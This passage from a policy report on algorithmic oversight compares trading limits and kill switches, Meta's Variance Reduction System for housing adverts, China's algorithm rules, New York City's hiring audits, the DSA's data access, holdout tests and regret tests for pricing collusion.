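Meituan averages 700 orders a second, so checking each one for 30 seconds would require 21,000 reviewers at work at any given time. Customers would also have to wait for the check. Sterz and colleagues note that a reviewer who has only a split second to override an output may have no causal power, even if the override button works.

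Some decisions, such as account closures, can wait for human review. Reviewing Foodinho's 148 closures a day would take about 25 hours of work at ten minutes each, and a rider would usually prefer a slow decision to a wrong one. Companies can also make quick decisions easier to reverse, for example by refunding an overcharge, but they can't go back and give a courier last Friday's orders.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three oversight roles. People "in the loop" approve each decision, people "on the loop" step in when something unusual happens, and people "over the loop" set objectives and review overall performance. The paper recommends combining these roles, with a person approving each decision that is high-value or affects vulnerable people. People over the loop can supervise a very large system, but they notice harm to individuals late.

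When a system acts faster than people can, someone has to decide in advance when the software should stop. A delivery platform could automatically restore its previous ranking if orders in any district fell by more than a set amount, but that amount is hard to choose. A 5% limit would have allowed the change that reduced the northern couriers' orders by 3%, while a rainy week might trigger a 1% limit.

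## Can results be overseen without reading outputs?

Stock exchanges have used automatic limits for years because nobody could read millions of orders as they arrive. Their rules mostly cover what trading software does, while other oversight systems measure who received what. Both require someone to choose a measure and a target, and a company may meet the target without fixing the problem.

### Trading limits and kill switches

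Since 2011 American brokers have had to check each order before it reaches an exchange. They must block it if it is far too large, has an obviously wrong price or would take a customer past a credit limit. EU rules that took effect in 2018 also require alerts within five seconds of a problem and a kill switch that cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. Firms keep records of their orders, including cancelled ones, so exchanges and regulators can search them for manipulation.

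None of this requires anyone to understand a trading strategy, but the limits work only if they can stop an order. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the account involved had a $2 million limit, but that Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that would halt trading. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

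Limits can also stop only part of an error. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader could dismiss a pop-up without reading all the warnings in it, and no hard limit rejected the whole order. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

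The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows why exchanges need limits of their own. According to American regulators, a fund company's algorithm was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other traders' software passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. (The exchange disputed that this order caused the crash.) Prices began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. But on 24 August 2015, almost 1,300 automatic halts in American shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

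Order records help detect slower harms, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand. The deceptive orders never become trades, so trade records alone would not show them. JPMorgan paid $920 million in 2020 over spoofing that had gone on for about eight years. In 2024 regulators fined the bank again because it had failed to monitor billions of orders on at least 30 trading venues.

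A delivery platform could copy the limits fairly easily, for example by blocking any update that moves a district's orders by more than 5% in a day. Copying the surveillance would be harder. Financial regulators can compare trading orders across many firms because the firms report them in a common format, and the law defines manipulation. Ranking and dispatch systems have no common reporting format, and causing a 3% loss of orders isn't an offence.

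### Meta's target for housing adverts

The US Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta set a numerical target for results. Researchers had shown that Facebook's software delivered adverts to skewed audiences even when advertisers hadn't asked for this. The department called the case its first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but tiny relative to its revenue. The more important term required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

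The system works in four steps:

1. It samples the advert's eligible audience, meaning people who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any advert on Meta in the previous 30 days. It calculates each group's share of that audience, giving more weight to people who saw more adverts.
2. Once the advert is running, it measures each group's share of the times the advert appeared on a screen, which advertisers call impressions.
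3. It calculates the "variance" between the two sets of shares.
4. It raises or lowers the advert's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together.

Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The formula for variance is

Variance = ½ × sum of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible audience for a flat's ad is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, while the impressions split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The variance is ½ × (10 + 5 + 5 + 0), or 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users.

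The target was the share of housing adverts that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. The target rose in stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table covers adverts with more than 1,000 impressions and uses figures from the 2023 and 2024 editions of *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

| Adverts within the limit | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
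|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the separate targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, which is unsurprising because Guidehouse started from totals that Meta supplied. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent.

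Guidehouse's more useful work was testing Meta's method on artificial data. Meta adds random noise to its race estimates to protect privacy, and in the first review this usually made the results look worse. Meta's rule of assigning someone to a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50% mattered more. When Guidehouse raised this threshold to 60% and left out the noise, the share of artificial adverts within the 10% limit fell from 96% to 59.5%. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold as standard practice, but this technical choice, which few people would think to question, made a larger difference than any of the margins by which Meta passed.

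### Did the system help anyone find a home?

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS from outside Meta in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They ran 36 pairs of adverts, with VRS on for one copy and off for the other. They turned VRS on by labelling adverts for things like golf and hair products as housing adverts. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget, to audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

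Without VRS, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This is good evidence that the system changed who saw adverts, but weaker evidence that Meta matched the audiences to the eligible shares, because the researchers had no access to those shares and estimated them from the average results of the adverts that used VRS.

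Adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both of the groups compared saw less of it. The shares became more equal partly because fewer people saw the advert, even though the policy was meant to widen access to housing.

Imana and colleagues found two ways that Meta could meet the target without helping many people. The target counts impressions, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The target also gives every advert the same weight, however many people see it. Using data on political adverts, the researchers calculated that 79% of impressions could fall outside the limit if Meta left out the largest 19% of adverts, as the 10% target for race allows. They don't claim that Meta did this.

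Meta also applied VRS voluntarily to job and credit adverts, where it had not agreed to a public target. When the hair-product advert was labelled as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black, compared with 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert and 60–65% without VRS. This was one advert tested on three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version changed delivery much less than the housing version did.

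When the researchers used a simpler method, giving each group its own campaign and budget, they reached more people in every group than VRS did, and at a lower cost. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that an advertiser could use this method to match its own idea of fairness, such as an audience that mirrors the local population. But Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules bar housing advertisers from choosing an audience by gender, so most would need their own customer lists or Meta's help to use it.

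### After June 2026

The agreement's term ended on 27 June 2026. Neither side seems to have announced an extension or said whether VRS is still running. As of its last update in November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed no court filings after January 2023. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reviews, but it was last updated in January 2025.

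The limits on how advertisers can target housing adverts still seem to be in place. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log of changes to its advertising tools, does not mention any loosening of them up to early November. But VRS works inside the delivery system, so Meta could turn it off or weaken it without changing anything an advertiser sees. Researchers could probably find out whether it had by repeating the paired test, at $40 a pair.

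### China's rules by function

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, come closest to regulating back-end optimisation itself. They apply to online services that use algorithms to generate content, personalise recommendations, rank or select items, filter search results, or make dispatch and scheduling decisions. They apply without proof that a user read an output or that the system made a decision about a particular person.

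The duties vary by function. Platforms may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and they must let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest when designing algorithms that assign orders, set pay and working hours, and give rewards or penalties. Providers must also regularly review their models and the results. The rules would cover the northern couriers but set no limit on lost orders.

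Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan. The public summaries are short and general. The regulator receives more detail, including a self-assessment, but outsiders can't use this extra material to check the results.

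Fines under the rules are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The regulator has relied more on campaigns, including one from November 2024 to February 2025 that told platforms to check themselves for echo chambers, manipulated rankings, unfair prices and delivery times that put couriers at risk. Companies made changes. Even before the rules took effect, Meituan had responded to official pressure by explaining that it estimates each delivery time in four ways and gives the courier the longest. There is little public evidence on whether such changes reduced accidents or raised pay.

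The same rules require platforms to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", so regulating ranking by its results can also let a government decide what people should see.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

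The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though it might face a discrimination lawsuit. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

Most employers have published nothing. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. We can't tell from this how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the software's output outweighs other factors or overrules a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. An employer can avoid the audit by maintaining that a recruiter makes the decision, though the hiring experiments suggest that the recruiter may still follow the software most of the time.

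Enforcement has depended on complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer department had received only two complaints in about two years. Rejected candidates have little reason to complain about scoring software if they don't know it was used. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

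### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether a platform has met its duties, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can confirm that a platform assessed a risk without measuring the size of the risk themselves. In the first round of reports, which platforms published in late 2024, some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on matters that the European Commission was already investigating.

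The law therefore also lets outside researchers request access to data that a platform has already made public, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, but it must propose another way to supply suitable data.

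In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The decision covered misleading blue "verified" ticks, a poor public archive of adverts, and obstacles to researchers. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for instance by scraping. X has challenged the decision in court. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce access to data, but the decision did not cover how X's ranking affects people.

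The five regimes leave the important choices to different people.

| Regime | What it measures | Who holds the data | Who sets the target | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading rules | Orders, prices and exposure | Firms, exchanges and regulators | Firms set many limits; the law defines manipulation | Set the limits too high |
| Meta settlement | Groups' shares of impressions | Meta | Meta and the Justice Department | Show adverts repeatedly to the same people |
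| China's rules | Varies by function | Companies, with filings to the regulator | The government | File a vague description |
| New York City | Selection rates by sex and race | Employers and software vendors | Nobody | Say that a recruiter decides |
| DSA | Systemic risks | Platforms, with access for researchers | Platforms choose measures; the Commission judges them | Choose a measure that misses the harm |

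### Holdouts and test accounts

The most direct way to measure an algorithm's effect is a randomised holdout. A company keeps a random group of users on the old system, gives everyone else the new one and compares the results.

Suppose the delivery platform handles 40,000 orders a week, half of them from restaurants in the north, and keeps 10% of customers on the old ranking. Those customers place 4,000 orders a week, and 50% still go to northern restaurants. Among the other 36,000 orders, the share is 48.5%. After one week the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. After four weeks it is about 3.6, so chance is unlikely to explain it. (Both figures are slightly too high because some customers order several times.) Rain doesn't bias the comparison because it affects both groups.

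A holdout can still mislead if the groups affect each other, as when they compete for the same couriers. On advertising platforms, the delivery software can also spoil the comparison. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examines tests in which Meta's system shows two versions of an advert to different kinds of people. One version may then get more clicks because of its audience. A company that runs its own holdout can also choose which outcomes to report, unless a regulator makes it name them in advance.

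Outsiders can use test accounts instead. They create pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as age or location, have software perform the same actions on both, and compare what each account is shown. They also need pairs of identical accounts, because feeds and prices vary for other reasons. A difference between two unlike accounts counts as evidence only if it is larger than the difference between two identical ones.

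Test accounts are cheap and don't expose anyone's data, but they may not behave like people, and a company may recognise the accounts. In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers in cities where the service was restricted, and that the app had shown those officials cars that didn't exist.

### Donated data and performative power

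Data donation avoids this problem because the records come from real users. Volunteers install a browser extension or request their own data from the company, and researchers combine the records. The British Uber drivers did this, and the volunteers who compared Instacart prices in effect did the same. But volunteers aren't a random sample, and the company may object. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts through volunteers' browsers. Facebook cited privacy and its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the settlement didn't prevent such research.

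These methods measure what an algorithm has done. Performative power, the measure behind the browser experiment on Google, concerns what a platform could do. For people's outcome y and the changes f that the platform could make, the formula is

Power = largest value, over all f, of the average |y with f − y now|

Swapping the top two results cut the original top result's click rate by 19 percentage points, so Google's power over the participants' clicks was at least that large.

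A regulator could use this measure to decide which platforms to watch, without first proving that any of them did harm. The measure wouldn't show whether a platform had used its power, or whether using it would be bad. For example, a search engine uses the same power when it moves a fraudulent shop from first place to tenth as when it demotes a rival.

### Testing pricing software from its logs

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a way for regulators to test pricing software without reading its code or finding an agreement. The test measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

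The two invented firms from the discussion of collusion show how the test works. Each earns 50 a period while both charge a high price, and a firm that undercuts the other earns 90 for one period. Suppose the seller's software charges the lower price in a random 1% of periods, so that its log contains the information the test needs. After 1,000 periods:

1. The regulator takes the 990 periods at the high price, with an average profit of 50.
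2. It uses the 10 periods at the low price to estimate what undercutting would have earned, which is 90.
3. It subtracts one from the other. The regret is 40 a period, so the seller fails.

A seller in a competitive market would pass. If both firms charge the low price and earn 20, and a firm that raised its price on its own would earn only 5, neither has any regret.

The test works because it leaves out future consequences. A colluding firm gives up 40 today because it expects its rival to retaliate otherwise, but the test doesn't accept expected retaliation as a justification. A seller whose software is bad at setting prices would also fail, so failure doesn't prove collusion.

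The main practical problem is the amount of data needed. If the standard deviation of profit across periods is 60, 10 low-price periods give a standard error of about 19, just enough to detect a regret of 40. Detecting a regret of 4 would take about 1,000 low-price periods, or 100,000 periods in total. A shop that changes its price every hour would need more than 11 years to produce that much data, although a regulator could shorten this by combining data from similar products. The regulator would also need to know the seller's costs, because a high price can be the best choice for a firm with high costs.

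### Privacy, secrecy, cost and fairness

Measuring unequal treatment usually requires sensitive data. Meta had to estimate users' race to find out whether its adverts reached different races equally, and it added noise so that nobody could recover the estimate for any one person. The American database of share trading raised similar privacy concerns, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send the database customers' names, addresses and birth years. Vetting who can use sensitive data and keeping it on secure computers reduce the risk, but make it harder for other researchers to check a result.

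Trade secrets are a weaker objection to measuring results than to publishing code. Imana and colleagues measured results using only an advertiser's account, and a regulator can examine price logs in private. Companies have a better argument against publishing the exact weights used in a ranking, because spammers and sellers would use them to rank higher.

Cost is a serious problem for small companies, and the burden of oversight may fall on others. Meta's advertisers paid more to reach each person, and holdouts keep some users on a worse system if the new one is an improvement. The share-trading database had a budget of nearly $250 million for 2024. No regulator could justify spending that much on every shop's search box, but a holdout on a large platform may cost little because the company already runs such tests.

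The hardest disagreement is over which result is right. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that VRS doesn't directly use people's race or sex to set bids, but that if it succeeds, it has the same effect as if it did. Supporters would see this as a correction and critics as a quota.

People who agree that men and women should have an equal chance of seeing a job advert can still disagree about what to equalise. Suppose 2% of men and 1.6% of women click on an advert. Showing it to 500 of each produces 10 clicks from men and 8 from women. Getting equal clicks from 1,000 viewers would mean showing it to about 444 men and 556 women. With these click rates, the platform can't equalise both views and clicks, so somebody has to choose. Meta and the Justice Department negotiated in private, without people looking for homes, and chose to match the audience that sees an advert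 to the audience eligible to see it.
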